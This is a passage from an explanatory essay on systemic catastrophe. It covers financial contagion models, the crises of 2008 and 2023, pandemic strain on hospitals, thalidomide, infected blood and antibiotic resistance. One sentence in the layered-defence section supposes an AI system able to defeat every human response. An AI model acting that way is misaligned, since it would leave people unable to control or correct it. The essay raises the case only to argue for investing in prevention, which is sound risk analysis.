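If the global system affects nearly every catastrophe, as this framework suggests, hardly any catastrophe is purely direct. The two rows of the table above are therefore better treated as ends of a scale, based on how much of the expected harm would come through failing systems. Most of the harm from a moderate asteroid strike might come that way, but almost none would if the asteroid melted the Earth's surface.

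### Should researchers study hazards one at a time?

One reason to study hazards separately is that a few could kill nearly everyone, whatever condition society was in. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2024) accepts this, even though it argues that researchers should look beyond hazards. It expresses existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. If a physics experiment could make the whole region around Earth uninhabitable, everyone would be exposed and nobody could survive, so people could lower the risk only by reducing the hazard.

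Prevention also tends to require specialist knowledge. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that natural and engineered pandemics might spread in the same way and damage the same systems, yet call for different policies. Keeping dangerous information from terrorists doesn't stop a virus from jumping from an animal to humans. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* still covers each hazard in its own chapter, including one on asteroids, although its conclusion stresses how interconnected global risks have become. A separate chapter makes sense for asteroids, because astronomers can look for them without understanding how the world economy works.

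Another objection is that saying "everything is connected" does not help anyone make a decision. A minister who hears that debt, drought, migration and war all affect one another still does not know which to spend money on. Supporters of the polycrisis idea partly agree. Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis* concedes that the term has to produce new insights for action and be more than a "shell concept". Arnscheidt and colleagues add that any institution people create to govern a complex system becomes part of that system and could make matters worse.

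Different hazards often do their damage through the same systems. *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and colleagues, sorts scenarios by the critical systems affected, the way harm spreads and the reasons prevention fails, so that researchers can see where the scenarios converge. Suppose, for illustration, that a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war and a crop disease each have a 1 per cent chance this century of ruining much of the world's harvest, and that half of such losses would end in mass famine. The chance of famine would be about 1.5 per cent. Eliminating one of the hazards would lower it to 1 per cent. Emergency food plans that halved the chance of famine after a ruined harvest would lower it to 0.75 per cent, without anyone having to predict which hazard would occur.

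Researchers who study each risk separately can also miss the side effects of a remedy. Liu and colleagues give the example of AI-enhanced surveillance, which might help governments stop someone from engineering a pandemic. It might also reveal the location of a rival's hidden nuclear weapons and so undermine deterrence. A specialist in either field could easily overlook the effect on the other.

The systemic approach can also produce specific advice. Arnscheidt and colleagues recommend building backups for critical infrastructure and dividing it into modules so that failures stay contained. In *Global Systemic Stresses*, Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025) distinguish slow "stresses" from the sudden "triggers" that set off a crisis. For COVID-19, the trigger was the virus's jump to humans, while the stresses included fast global transport and poorly equipped hospitals. They identify 14 such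 stresses, including the spread of AI, and suggest indicators for tracking each one. Tracking them can show a government which weaknesses are growing, though not when or where a crisis will begin.

The budget can be split between the two approaches. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe three layers of defence against extinction: preventing a catastrophe, responding before it becomes global, and ensuring that some people survive and recover. Extinction requires all three to fail, so its probability is the product of the chance that prevention fails, the chance that the response then fails, and the chance that nobody recovers. Halving any one of these chances halves the probability of extinction. They conclude that it is usually best to spend substantial amounts on every layer, though the right balance varies with the hazard. Food reserves could save many lives after an eruption but would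 do little against an AI system able to defeat every human response, so most of the effort against such a system would have to go into prevention.

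## Contagion and common exposure: financial crises

Finance has a long record of linked failures and the most exact models of them. These models help distinguish contagion from common exposure, which matters because a measure that limits one can increase the other.

### Five sources of systemic risk

*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), written by advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, groups the sources of systemic risk in finance into five categories. The first is liquidity mismatch. A bank takes deposits that customers can withdraw at any time and lends the money out for years. Depositors normally pay little attention to the bank's health, especially if the government insures their deposits. If something makes them doubt the bank's health, they all want their money at once, and the bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough.

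Another source of systemic risk is common exposure, where one shock, such as a wave of mortgage defaults, hits many lenders at once. Cecchetti and colleagues compare a financial system with this weakness to a biological system without diversity, which one change in climate can destroy. Interconnectedness means institutions have claims on each other. In a chain, one default affects every institution further down the line. In a hub-and-spoke network, many small firms are exposed to one large firm but not to each other.

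A lack of substitutes can be dangerous even where nobody owes anybody money. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled millions of Windows computers, and someone had to repair each one by hand. Finance similarly relies on Visa and Mastercard, and on the clearing houses that stand between buyers and sellers in some derivatives markets. The last source of systemic risk is leverage, which is how much a firm borrows relative to its own funds. In a boom, rising prices make collateral more valuable, so firms can borrow more and bid prices higher. When prices fall, collateral loses value and firms can borrow less, which pushes prices down further.

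Cecchetti and colleagues attribute all five partly to limited liability and government safety nets, which encourage banks to take more risk than is good for society.

Of the five categories, only interconnectedness and common exposure count as links between failures under the working test. Leverage and liquidity mismatch affect how large a shock it takes to cause a failure, and a lack of substitutes affects how much people suffer afterwards. The categories also overlap, since a hub that fails is a common exposure for every institution connected to it.

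### A chain of defaults

When several firms owe each other money and cannot all pay in full, what each can pay depends on what the others pay it. Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, showed how to find payments that are consistent with one another. In their model, a firm pays in full if it can. Otherwise, its creditors share everything it has in proportion to what it owes them.

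Glasserman and Young (2016), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, a survey of this research, write the rule as

p_i = min[ P_i , max(0, c_i − x_i + Σ_j a_ji p_j) ]

Here p_i is what firm i pays and P_i is what it owes. Its assets outside the network are c_i, and x_i is the loss on them. The last term is what i receives from other firms, where a_ji is the share of firm j's debts owed to i.

Suppose bank A has assets of 110 and owes bank B 100. Bank B has 10 in other assets and owes bank C 90. Bank C has 20 in other assets and owes its depositors 90. All three are solvent, with equity (assets minus debts) of 10, 20 and 20. Then A loses 70 of its assets. To find how much each bank pays, we assume that all three pay in full, check which ones can't, and repeat the check with the lower payments until nothing changes.

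| Round | A pays B | B pays C | C pays depositors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays in full | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| 1 | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| 3 | 40 | 50 | 70 |

All three banks fail, although B and C made no bad investments apart from their loans to other banks. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and is unique under mild conditions. This is obvious when debts form a chain, but much less so when they run in circles. Central banks have since used the model to study their own banking systems, and the Bank of England has extended it, according to *Sensitivity of the Eisenberg-Noe clearing vector to individual interbank liabilities* (2017).

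The total loss is still 70, of which the owners of the three banks bear 50 and the depositors 20. In this model, contagion changes who bears the loss but doesn't add to it. Glasserman and Young point out that real defaults also bring legal costs and delays. If each failure used up a tenth of the failed bank's remaining assets, A would pay 36, B about 41 and C about 55, so the depositors would lose about 35 instead of 20.

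The survey lists two further simplifications. The model leaves out that some creditors get paid before others. More seriously, it starts with somebody failing to pay, but a crisis can start when creditors merely fear a default.

### When more links help and when they hurt

Now suppose that instead of owing 100 to B, A owes 20 to each of five banks, each with equity of 20. A still pays only 40 of the 100 it owes, so each of the five banks loses 12 and survives.

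Allen and Gale's *Financial Contagion* (2000) gives the classic version of this argument for shortages of cash. In its model, banks in four regions hold deposits with one another. The number of people who need their money early varies by region, so a region with spare cash can help one that is short. The deposits move cash between regions but can't add to the total. If the whole system is short, banks withdraw their deposits from each other to avoid selling long-term investments at a loss. These withdrawals cancel out, so the troubled region gains no cash from them.

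The outcome depends on the pattern of links. If every region has deposits in every other, each has to sell a few investments and the system may survive. If each has deposits only with a neighbour, the neighbour takes the whole loss and may fail, which then endangers the region next to it. Distant banks have no reason to help until the trouble reaches them. *Financial Contagion Revisited* (2017) extends the result to more general networks, but adds that large shocks are more likely to bring down every institution when the institutions are connected.

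If two banks like A each owe 20 to each of the same five creditor banks and fail together, each creditor loses 24. That is more than its equity of 20, so all five creditors fail too.

In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) proved that, among equal-sized banks, a densely connected network limits failures when shocks are small but loses this advantage above a sharp threshold. For small shocks, a network in which every bank borrows equally from every other has the fewest failures, and a ring, in which each bank borrows from a single neighbour, has the most. Above the threshold, the fully connected network is as fragile as the ring, and every bank in it fails. If n banks each have a − v left after paying their outside creditors, and p of the banks suffer a shock, the threshold for each shock is n(a − v)/p. If two banks are hit at once,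 each shock therefore needs to be only half as large as a single shock would to make every bank fail.

Glasserman and Young show that, in a simple case, this threshold is the total net worth of the banking system. The numbers above fit this result. With one bank like A, the six banks have equity of 110 and losses of 70. With two, the seven banks have equity of 120 and losses of 140, so their equity cannot absorb the losses, however the banks share them.

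Acemoglu and colleagues found that loosely connected groups of banks do better when shocks are large. If the two failing banks had each borrowed 100 from a different creditor bank, only two of the five creditor banks would have failed. But counting failures leaves out the losses to the failed creditor banks' own creditors, which would have totalled 80, compared with 20 if all five banks had shared the loss and failed. If those who bear these losses are households, they might prefer the connected network.

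Links between banks also change how banks behave. Glasserman and Young describe a model by Sandro Brusco and Fabio Castiglionesi in which banks that can count on one another for cash make riskier investments. In this model, the fully connected network is less stable than the ring.

### Why spreading cannot remove a shared loss

The two banks in the example might have had no dealings with each other. If both had lent to the same property developers, a single fall in property prices would have been enough to make both fail.

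The formula for pooled insurance in the first section also measures this problem. Suppose n banks each have losses with variance s², and any two banks' losses have correlation r. The variance of their average loss adds up n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², then divides by n². This simplifies to

s²[(1 − r)/n + r]

As with the insured houses, only the first term shrinks as n grows. When r is positive, each bank's loss can be thought of as the sum of a part that all banks share and a part specific to that bank. Averaging lets one bank's good luck offset another's bad luck but leaves the shared part unchanged. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance would stay above 0.3s² even with a million banks.

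Banks can also increase r by diversifying. For example, two banks might share two loan books, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of losing 30. Each bank could hold one whole book or half of both.

| | One book each | Half of both |
|---|---|---|
| Equity of 20: a given bank fails | 10% | 1% |
| Equity of 20: both banks fail | 1% | 1% |
| Equity of 10: a given bank fails | 10% | 19% |
| Equity of 10: both banks fail | 1% | 19% |

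With equity of 20, sharing the books makes each bank much safer and does not make a double failure more likely. With equity of 10, a loss on either book makes both banks fail. Glasserman and Young report a similar contrast in a model by Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi. The network amplifies shocks least when every firm holds the same mix of assets if leverage is low, but when the firms form two groups with no assets in common if leverage is high.

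### Forced sales and endogenous risk

In practice, banks and funds also react to losses, and their reactions can cause further losses. For example, a fund with assets of 100 and debt of 90 has equity of 10. If it may hold assets worth at most ten times its equity, a 2 per cent fall in prices leaves it with assets of 98 and equity of 8, so it may hold only 80 and has to sell 18. If that sale pushes the price down by another 1 per cent, it has to sell 7.2 more. Other funds that own the same asset lose money too, even if they have never dealt with the first one.

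In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) call risk "endogenous" when it comes from shocks that a system generates and amplifies internally. This happens when people react to their environment and their reactions change it. Their example is London's Millennium Bridge, which began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000. People adjusted their stance whenever the bridge moved, which put them in step and pushed it further. Danielsson and Shin report that, in later tests, the movement grew only slightly with up to 156 people on the bridge but rose sharply with ten more.

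They argue that risk managers treat markets like roulette, where bets don't affect the outcome, but that in a crisis markets are more like poker, where they do. Their clearest example is the stock market crash of October 1987. Many funds used "portfolio insurance", which imitates a put option, a contract that pays out when a share price falls. If Π is the option's price and p is the share's, the fund has to hold a position of Δ = dΠ/dp in the shares. For a put, Δ is negative and becomes more negative as p falls, so the fund has to sell more shares as the price drops.

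Funds managed about $100 billion under formal programmes of this kind, around 3 per cent of the market's value. Between 14 and 16 October 1987 the market fell by about 10 per cent. Under their models, the funds needed to sell $12 billion, but they had sold only about $4 billion by the weekend. When trading opened on Monday 19 October, there were too few buyers for the remaining orders, and much of the market stopped working.

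A similar loop developed in 1998. Long-Term Capital Management had bought assets that were hard to sell and bet against similar assets that were easy to sell, expecting their prices to converge. Its profits attracted imitators, who narrowed the price gaps and then borrowed more to maintain their returns. When some of them began to close their positions, prices moved against the rest. Their lenders then demanded more collateral, which forced them to sell too. On 7 and 8 October, investors who had borrowed yen to buy dollar assets rushed to reverse the trade, and the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112.

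The three crashes that Danielsson and Shin examine suggest that past prices are a poor guide to risk when many investors hold the same position with borrowed money. Three crashes can't establish their stronger conclusions, that endogenous risk does the greatest damage in financial markets and that a collapse is nearly certain under the right conditions. Danielsson and Shin chose episodes in which the feedback was visible and did not count the times when similar trades ended without a crash. Violent price movements also don't always harm the wider economy. After the 1987 crash, the United States had no recession until 1990.

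### The crisis of 2008

The 2008 crisis involved all five sources. American mortgage debt roughly doubled between 2001 and 2007, to more than $10 trillion. About $1.3 trillion of this was subprime, lent to people with weak credit. Banks pooled mortgages into securities and sold them to dealers. The dealers used the securities as collateral to borrow from commercial banks, which borrowed in turn from money-market funds, where households kept savings. Each lender in this chain could know less about the original loans than the one before.

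Much of this borrowing was very short-term. According to the official *Financial Crisis Inquiry Report* (2011), the investment bank Bear Stearns ended 2007 with $11.8 billion of equity and $383.6 billion of liabilities, and was borrowing as much as $70 billion overnight. A 3 per cent fall in the value of its assets would have wiped out its equity, and its overnight lenders could refuse to renew their loans the next morning. They did so in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought the firm with help from the Federal Reserve.

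An earlier warning came in the first week of August 2007. Glasserman and Young describe how some hedge funds needed cash, perhaps because of mortgage losses, and sold American shares, which were their easiest assets to sell. Within days, other funds with similar trading strategies suffered large losses, although the shares had no direct connection with mortgages.

The insurer AIG had sold guarantees, known as credit default swaps, on pools of assets that included subprime mortgages. In many and perhaps most cases, losses on the pools never reached the level at which AIG would have had to pay. But the guarantees became more valuable as the mortgages deteriorated, and AIG's contracts let its customers demand collateral to match. Meeting those demands used up AIG's cash in the summer of 2008.

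Lehman Brothers, which had assets of about $639 billion, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recounts that over the preceding weekend a group of banks failed to agree on a rescue and two last-minute deals fell through. On 16 September the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion, which let AIG pay the banks it had insured.

On the same day, the Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund, announced that its shares were worth 97 cents instead of the expected dollar. The fund held $785 million of Lehman's debt, just over 1 per cent of its assets. Within a week, investors withdrew about $300 billion from similar funds, including some that held no Lehman debt. Those funds had been buying commercial paper, the short-term debt that large companies use to pay their bills. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, used this chain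 of events to explain to the inquiry how Lehman's failure caused problems for General Motors, in remarks quoted by Crane Data. The Treasury stopped the run on 19 September by guaranteeing the funds. American unemployment rose from 5 per cent at the end of 2007 to 10 per cent in October 2009.

### How much of 2008 was contagion?

Lehman's default caused direct losses, most notably at the Reserve Primary Fund, but many of Lehman's trading partners had some protection. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission notes that partners in its derivatives contracts could end them and seize any Lehman collateral they held. Glasserman and Young conclude that the days after the bankruptcy looked more like a funding run than a cascade of defaults.

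A funding run can spread from bank to bank without any default. In a model by Gai, Haldane and Kapadia, which Glasserman and Young describe, banks that lose funding call in their loans to other banks. A bank that loses 50 of funding and has 10 in cash needs to call in only 40. If it fears further losses, it may call in everything it has lent to other banks, perhaps 200, passing on a larger shock than it received. In their simulations, adding links between banks first raised the probability of a crisis and then lowered it, but crises became steadily more severe as links were added.

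*How Large Are Default Spillovers in the U.S. Financial System?*, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York published in 2019, calculates an upper limit on how much default spillovers between financial firms could have added to losses. No one has a full record of which firm owes what to which, so the calculation instead uses each firm's probability of default, its assets outside the financial system and the share of its debts owed to other financial firms. It covers institutions with about 85 per cent of American financial assets. The upper limit was low from 2002 to 2007 and peaked in the first quarter of 2009, when spillovers could have added at most 40 per cent to the initial losses.

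So even at the peak, chains of default added at most $40 to every $100 of expected direct losses, and the true figure could have been close to zero. For the third quarter of 2008, the economists constructed the most and least dangerous networks that fitted their data, and expected spillovers were about ten times as large in the most dangerous network as in the least.

This is good evidence that chains of default were a minor part of the losses, but it has two limits. First, the ceiling leaves out runs and forced sales. Young and Glasserman (2014) stress in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* that bankruptcy costs and falling confidence can magnify shocks well beyond simple spillovers of this kind. Second, governments intervened before defaults could finish spreading. The inquiry thought that AIG's default could have brought down the banks it had insured, but nobody can test that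 now. Similarly, when Continental Illinois failed in 1984, the government protected the creditors whose losses would have shown whether the failure could spread.

The evidence for common exposure is stronger. Bernanke told the inquiry that 12 of the 13 most important American financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two. Debts to Lehman can't explain that, because many of these firms were already in trouble before Lehman failed. They all had large holdings tied to mortgages, had little equity and relied on short-term lenders.

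The run on money-market funds does not fit neatly into either category. Investors in a fund with no Lehman debt had suffered no loss, but they could not be sure what else the fund held. In Ricardo Caballero and Alp Simsek's model of this kind of uncertainty, banks that do not know how closely they are linked to a failing bank prepare for the worst, and a large enough shock makes them all sell risky assets at once. More banks fail than would if everyone could see the network of links. The most plausible account of 2008 is that common exposure made the system fragile, Lehman's failure revealed how fragile it was, and runs and forced sales caused much of the remaining damage.

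### Silicon Valley Bank and the question of size

If chains of default were the main danger, regulators could concentrate on the largest and best-connected firms. Silicon Valley Bank is a test of that approach. At the end of 2022 it was the sixteenth-largest American bank, with assets of about $209 billion, or roughly 1 per cent of the banking system. After 2008, Congress applied stricter rules to banks with more than $50 billion of assets, but in 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion, more than Silicon Valley Bank held.

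Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, mostly with government backing. These were safe from default but lost value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. About 94 per cent of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000, and many belonged to technology companies that shared investors and advisers. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw about $100 billion more on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning.

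Silicon Valley Bank owed most of its money to depositors and little to other banks. Glasserman and Young describe a "contagion index" that multiplies two quantities. The first is a firm's assets outside the financial system minus its net worth, which is the most it could fail to pay if those assets became worthless. The second is the share of its liabilities that it owes to other financial firms. By such a measure, Silicon Valley Bank could have passed on very little of its losses to other financial firms. But depositors elsewhere looked for banks with the same weaknesses and began to withdraw their money. Signature Bank failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic failed on 1 May. The common exposure was real, since American banks together had about $620 billion of unrealised losses on their bonds.

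On 12 March the government declared a systemic risk exception, which let it protect every depositor at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature. The Federal Reserve also offered to lend to banks against their bonds at face value. Officials treated the two failures as systemic even though their rules had not put either bank in the most dangerous class.

They may have overreacted. Most American banks had more insured deposits than these three, and because the government stepped in, nobody knows how far the withdrawals would have gone. The episode is still good evidence against using size alone to judge systemic risk. A middle-sized bank can start a run if many other banks resemble it, and a list of large banks doesn't show how similar banks across the system are.

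### What the reforms achieved

In 2002, Danielsson and Shin criticized regulators for looking at each institution on its own. A rule that makes one bank safer by forcing it to sell assets can harm the others if all banks must follow it at once. After 2008, regulators adopted more "macroprudential" rules, which aim to keep the whole financial system stable and not only each firm.

The international agreement Basel III addresses leverage by raising the minimum for shareholders' equity from 2 per cent of a bank's risk-weighted assets to 4.5 per cent, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent and a surcharge for the largest banks. It addresses liquidity mismatch by requiring banks to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. Regulators also raise a "countercyclical" buffer in booms so that they can release it in a slump. The Bank of England cut the UK's countercyclical buffer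 to zero in March 2020 so that banks could keep lending. British regulators had improvised a similar measure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when they suspended a solvency test that might have forced life insurers to sell shares into a falling market.

To limit contagion, the Basel rules cap a bank's exposure to any one counterparty at 25 per cent of its core capital, or 15 per cent if both are among the world's most systemically important banks. In the worked example, bank B had lent A five times its own equity of 20. Under the 25 per cent limit, B could have lent only 5, and A's complete collapse would have left B with equity of 15. Glasserman and Young approve of capping the size of exposures rather than their number, because many small links do no harm in themselves. The cap does not address the risk that twenty borrowers all fail for the same reason.

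Regulators also moved many derivatives to clearing houses, so that a bank no longer has to worry about each of its trading partners defaulting. This reduces the systemic risk from links between banks but increases the risk from the clearing houses themselves, which Cecchetti and colleagues describe as central nodes that cannot be allowed to fail. The Lamfalussy committee gave a similar warning about netting in 1990.

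Studies of the reforms consistently find that banks have more capital, but differ on how much safer that has made them. The FSB's own 2021 evaluation found that the reforms had made large banks more resilient and easier to wind up, but that gaps remained. In 2016, Natasha Sarin and Lawrence Summers examined market measures such as the volatility of bank shares and found little sign that investors thought the major banks much safer than before the crisis. Regulatory ratios count the capital on a bank's books, whereas share prices also reflect its expected profits, which had fallen.

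The evidence from actual shocks is also mixed. Large banks withstood the start of the pandemic in March 2020, but their borrowers received enormous government support. Investors again ran from money-market funds despite new rules, and the Federal Reserve again had to step in. The bank failures of 2023 came from rising interest rates and uninsured deposits, which the reforms had treated as less dangerous than bad loans.

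The New York Fed's upper bound on default spillovers returned to its pre-crisis level by 2015. This offers limited reassurance, because the measure was also low in 2007, when the system was about to fail. *Endogenous and systemic risk* (Daníelsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2013) suggests why this can happen. Investors act on how risky they think the market is, and their actions help determine how risky it becomes. A long calm encourages them to borrow more, so a measure based on recent prices can look best when the system is most fragile.

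## Transmission, overloaded capacity and shared supply: pandemics and medical technology

Economists borrowed the word "contagion" from medicine, where one person's infection actually causes the next. An epidemic becomes systemic when it damages services that both healthy and sick people rely on. Colds spread every winter without becoming systemic, because hospitals, shops and ports carry on as usual.

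### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects. It is roughly the person's number of contacts per day, multiplied by the chance of passing on the infection at each contact and by the number of days the person stays infectious. With 10 contacts a day, a 3 per cent chance at each and five infectious days, R is 10 × 0.03 × 5 = 1.5.

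One case leads on average to Rⁿ new cases in the nth generation of spread. If R is 1.5, there are about 58 cases in the tenth generation and 171 in total by then. If R is 0.9, the tenth generation averages only 0.35 cases, and the whole outbreak averages 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The threshold between growth and decline is 1, and fairly small changes can move a disease across it. Cutting any one of the three factors by just over a third brings R from 1.5 to below 1.

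Immunity also lowers R. If R₀ is the reproduction number when nobody is immune, and a share v of the population becomes immune, R falls to R₀(1 − v). Cases decline once v is above 1 − 1/R₀, which is two-thirds for a disease with an R₀ of 3. This assumes that people mix evenly and that immunity blocks infection completely, and neither was true of COVID-19.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly people spread a disease. Akira Endo and colleagues estimated from early COVID-19 outbreaks that about 10 per cent of infected people may have caused 80 per cent of infections. This matters because two diseases can both have an R of 1.5 but differ in how likely an outbreak is to last. If half of infected people infect one other person and half infect two, an outbreak never dies out by chance while most people are still susceptible. If instead nine in ten infect nobody and the tenth infects 15, an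 outbreak started by one traveller dies out about 94 per cent of the time. But if ten infected travellers arrive separately, there is nearly an even chance that at least one starts an outbreak that lasts. A country that has escaped so far may therefore have been lucky rather than well protected.

Uneven spread also makes some measures much more effective. A ban on large gatherings that stopped anyone from infecting more than five people would cut the R of the unevenly spread disease from 1.5 to 0.5, but would not change the R of the evenly spread one. The same reasoning lies behind limits on the most connected banks.

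### How COVID-19 overloaded hospitals

Infections can multiply, but the number of hospital beds is roughly fixed in the short run. Imagine an intensive care unit with 100 beds, of which 60 hold patients with other illnesses and five hold patients with a new disease. If the number of new-disease patients doubles every week, the unit is full after three weeks. A week later, 40 people who need a bed can't get one. Yet two weeks before the unit fills, 30 beds are empty, and a manager could reasonably think there is plenty of room.

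Several studies found that COVID-19 patients were more likely to die when intensive care was under strain. *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates* followed 8,516 patients in 88 American veterans' hospitals. Patients treated when demand for intensive care peaked had nearly twice the risk of death of those treated when demand was low. In Japan, *Increased national critical care demands were associated with a higher mortality* examined 8,327 patients on ventilators. Their risk of death rose with the number of critically ill patients in the country, but not with the number of new cases, which suggests that the cause was strain on intensive care and not simply a worse epidemic. Neither study proves that strain caused the deaths, because a crowded unit may admit only the sickest people.

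Deaths among patients without COVID-19 are a better test of whether the system was failing. *COVID-19 Admission Rates and Changes in Care Quality in US Hospitals* (Meille, Owens and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,283 hospitals in 2020 with the same hospitals a year earlier. In weeks when a hospital admitted at least 15 COVID-19 patients per 100 beds, deaths among its heart failure patients rose from 1.9 to about 2.3 per 100, and deaths among its hip fracture patients rose from about 1.4 to 1.7. In weeks with few COVID-19 admissions, neither figure clearly changed. Patients without COVID-19 were slightly younger and had fewer other illnesses in the busy weeks than in the quiet ones, so poorer health is unlikely to explain the increases. There was no clear increase in deaths among heart attack or stroke patients.

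In Canada, by contrast, *Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions* (McAlister, Chu and colleagues, 2023) found that as hospitals in Alberta and Ontario filled with COVID-19 patients, death rates rose among those patients but not among patients with five other common conditions. The odds of dying were 16 per cent higher for heart failure and 41 per cent higher for chronic lung disease or asthma than before the pandemic, but they did not rise and fall with the surges. In Austria, *Intensive care unit caseload and workload and their association with outcomes* found no significant link between overfull units and deaths across 2013–2022 as a whole, but did find one in 2020–2022. It seems that hospitals can often cope with being full, but that the pandemic sometimes pushed them past what they could handle.

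All these studies count only people who reached a hospital. *Impact of Hospital Strain on Excess Deaths During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (French, Hulse and colleagues, 2021) reports that visits to American emergency departments between March and May 2020 fell by 23 per cent for heart attacks and 20 per cent for strokes. The number of people having heart attacks and strokes probably did not fall that much, and some of those who stayed away must have died or become disabled because they were not treated.

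French and colleagues also estimated how deaths rise with hospital strain. In their model, about 12,000 excess deaths would follow within two weeks if intensive care units across the United States were 75 per cent full, and 80,000 once they passed 100 per cent. We would expect a steep rise when a system runs out of capacity, but these figures can't be read as deaths caused by full hospitals. They include people who died of COVID-19 itself, and a severe wave of infection raises both occupancy and deaths. French and colleagues treat occupancy as a marker of wider trouble, not as a direct cause.

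### Harm beyond the hospitals

Excess deaths are deaths above the number expected from earlier years. They capture the total effect of a pandemic, including deaths from undiagnosed infections and untreated illness. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.9 million excess deaths worldwide in 2020 and 2021, while countries reported 5.4 million deaths from COVID-19. Most of the difference is probably unrecorded COVID-19 deaths, so the total doesn't show how much of the disaster came from failing systems.

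The economic and social damage is easier to trace to linked failures. World output fell by about 3 per cent in 2020, and the World Bank estimated that about 70 million more people fell into extreme poverty. In 2021, 25 million children missed routine vaccinations, about 6 million more than in 2019. The virus filled hospital beds and kept nurses at home, so demand for care rose as supply fell. By April 2020, around 80 countries and territories had restricted exports of masks, medicines or other medical goods. Each government was trying to protect its own patients, but the restrictions worsened shortages in countries that produced none of these goods. Many poorer countries also ran short of oxygen, which *Infectious disease management in natural disasters* attributes to cost, infrastructure and poor access.

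People disagree about whether the virus or the lockdowns did the economic damage. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone-location data to compare American businesses on either side of boundaries where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60 per cent, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 percentage points of that, and most of the fall came from customers choosing to stay away. The study covers only the first months of the pandemic in one country, so it does not settle what long closures did later. It does suggest that leaving businesses open is not enough to keep an economy running normally during a pandemic, just as keeping a bank open is not enough to stop a run.

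### Thalidomide

Medical products can harm people on a large scale without infection. A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug could stop a baby's limbs from forming if taken in the early weeks of pregnancy. More than 10,000 children were born with severe defects before the company withdrew it in West Germany in November 1961. By then, doctors in Germany and Australia had linked the drug to the defects.

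This was common exposure in its simplest form. One child's injury did not make another's more likely, and the injuries had a single, removable cause. New cases ended within months once women stopped taking the drug.

### Infected blood

People with haemophilia bleed dangerously because their blood lacks a clotting protein, most often Factor VIII. From the early 1970s, manufacturers sold concentrated Factor VIII that patients could inject at home. They made it by mixing plasma, the liquid part of blood, from many donors. Britain did not make enough and imported much of its supply from the United States. The Royal Statistical Society's *The statistics behind the Infected Blood Inquiry* notes that companies there paid people for their plasma.

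Pooling makes losses easier for insurers to bear, but pooling plasma made the treatment more dangerous because one infectious donation could contaminate everything made from the pool. According to evidence collected by the Infected Blood Inquiry, the British public inquiry into the disaster, the scientist Roderick Murray had established that a large pool does not dilute a virus enough to make the plasma safe. If each donation has a chance p of carrying a virus, the chance that a pool of n donations contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses pool sizes close to those the inquiry reported and an illustrative rate of one infected donation in 1,000.

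| Donations in the pool | Chance that the pool is contaminated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 200 (slightly more than at Oxford in 1971) | 18% |
| 750 (Britain in 1975) | 53% |
| 6,000 (Britain from 1982 to 1985) | 99.8% |

A study of patients treated between 1978 and 1983, cited by the inquiry, found that close to 100 per cent caught hepatitis after their first exposure to concentrate. It made little difference whether the plasma came from British volunteers or commercial suppliers.

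The Infected Blood Inquiry's *The Report* (2024) estimates that about 1,250 people with bleeding disorders in Britain caught HIV, including about 380 children, and that three-quarters of the 1,250 have died. Thousands more caught hepatitis C. The largest group, about 26,800 people, caught hepatitis C from ordinary transfusions, which do not involve large pools. Their infections had a different common cause, the lack of donor screening. The inquiry attributes more than 3,000 deaths to infected blood, blood products and tissue.

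Reliance on the concentrate also made it hard to withdraw. In July 1983 an American advisory committee discussed whether companies should have to recall batches if a donor later turned out to have AIDS. Michael Rodell, a vice president of the manufacturer Armour, argued against compulsory recalls because one donor's plasma might be in 50 pools, and recalling them all could leave patients without treatment. He also said that paid donors gave plasma 40 to 60 times a year, so four infected people could contaminate the world's entire supply of Factor VIII.

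The Infected Blood Inquiry calls this a false choice, at least for Britain. Doctors there could have gone back to cryoprecipitate, an older treatment made from far fewer donations, or used more concentrate from British donors, who were then much less likely to carry HIV. But the inquiry accepts that nobody could easily have returned to small pools by the early 1980s, because doing so would have cut British production and increased imports of riskier American plasma. In its view, the real mistake was letting the pools grow so large.

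### Antibiotic resistance

When a patient takes an antibiotic, any bacteria that survive it have more room to grow. They can infect other people and pass their resistance genes to other bacteria. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic for a doubtful infection may be acting sensibly, because the patient may benefit and one course adds very little resistance. But the harm falls on everyone who might need the drug later. If a prescription is worth $50 to the patient and costs each of 1,000 other people ten cents, it does twice as much harm as good, and nobody involved has any reason to notice.

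A large international study in *The Lancet* estimated that antibiotic-resistant infections directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019. The estimate relies heavily on modelling because many countries collect little data. Many other treatments also depend on antibiotics. Surgeons use them to prevent infection during operations, and cancer patients need them when chemotherapy weakens their immune systems.

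### The intravenous fluid shortage

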